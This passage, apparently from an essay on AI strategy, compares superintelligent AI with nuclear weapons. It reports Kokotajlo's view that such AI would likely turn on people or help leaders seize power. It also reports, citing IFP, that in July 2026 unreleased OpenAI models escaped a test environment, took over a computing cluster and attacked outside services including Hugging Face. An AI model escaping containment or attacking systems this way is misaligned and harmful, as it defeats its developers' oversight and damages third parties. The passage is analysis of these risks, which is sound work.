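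Kokotajlo emphasises another difference, which is that AI may endanger whoever builds it. A country's own nuclear weapons are very unlikely to explode by accident, but he thinks superintelligent AI built under current conditions would more likely than not turn on people. AI could also help a president or a company take power at home, for which nuclear weapons are of little use. Leaders who share these fears have a reason for restraint that did not exist with nuclear latency. But the fears protect everyone only if they are widespread, because among thirty actors, the one least worried about losing control is the most likely to break out.

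An AI system might also break its limits without anyone deciding it should. IFP describes how, in July 2026, unreleased OpenAI models escaped from a closed test environment, took over one of the company's computing clusters and attacked outside services, including the AI platform Hugging Face. Threats of sanctions or sabotage can make a company take more care to prevent such accidents, but they cannot deter an accident.
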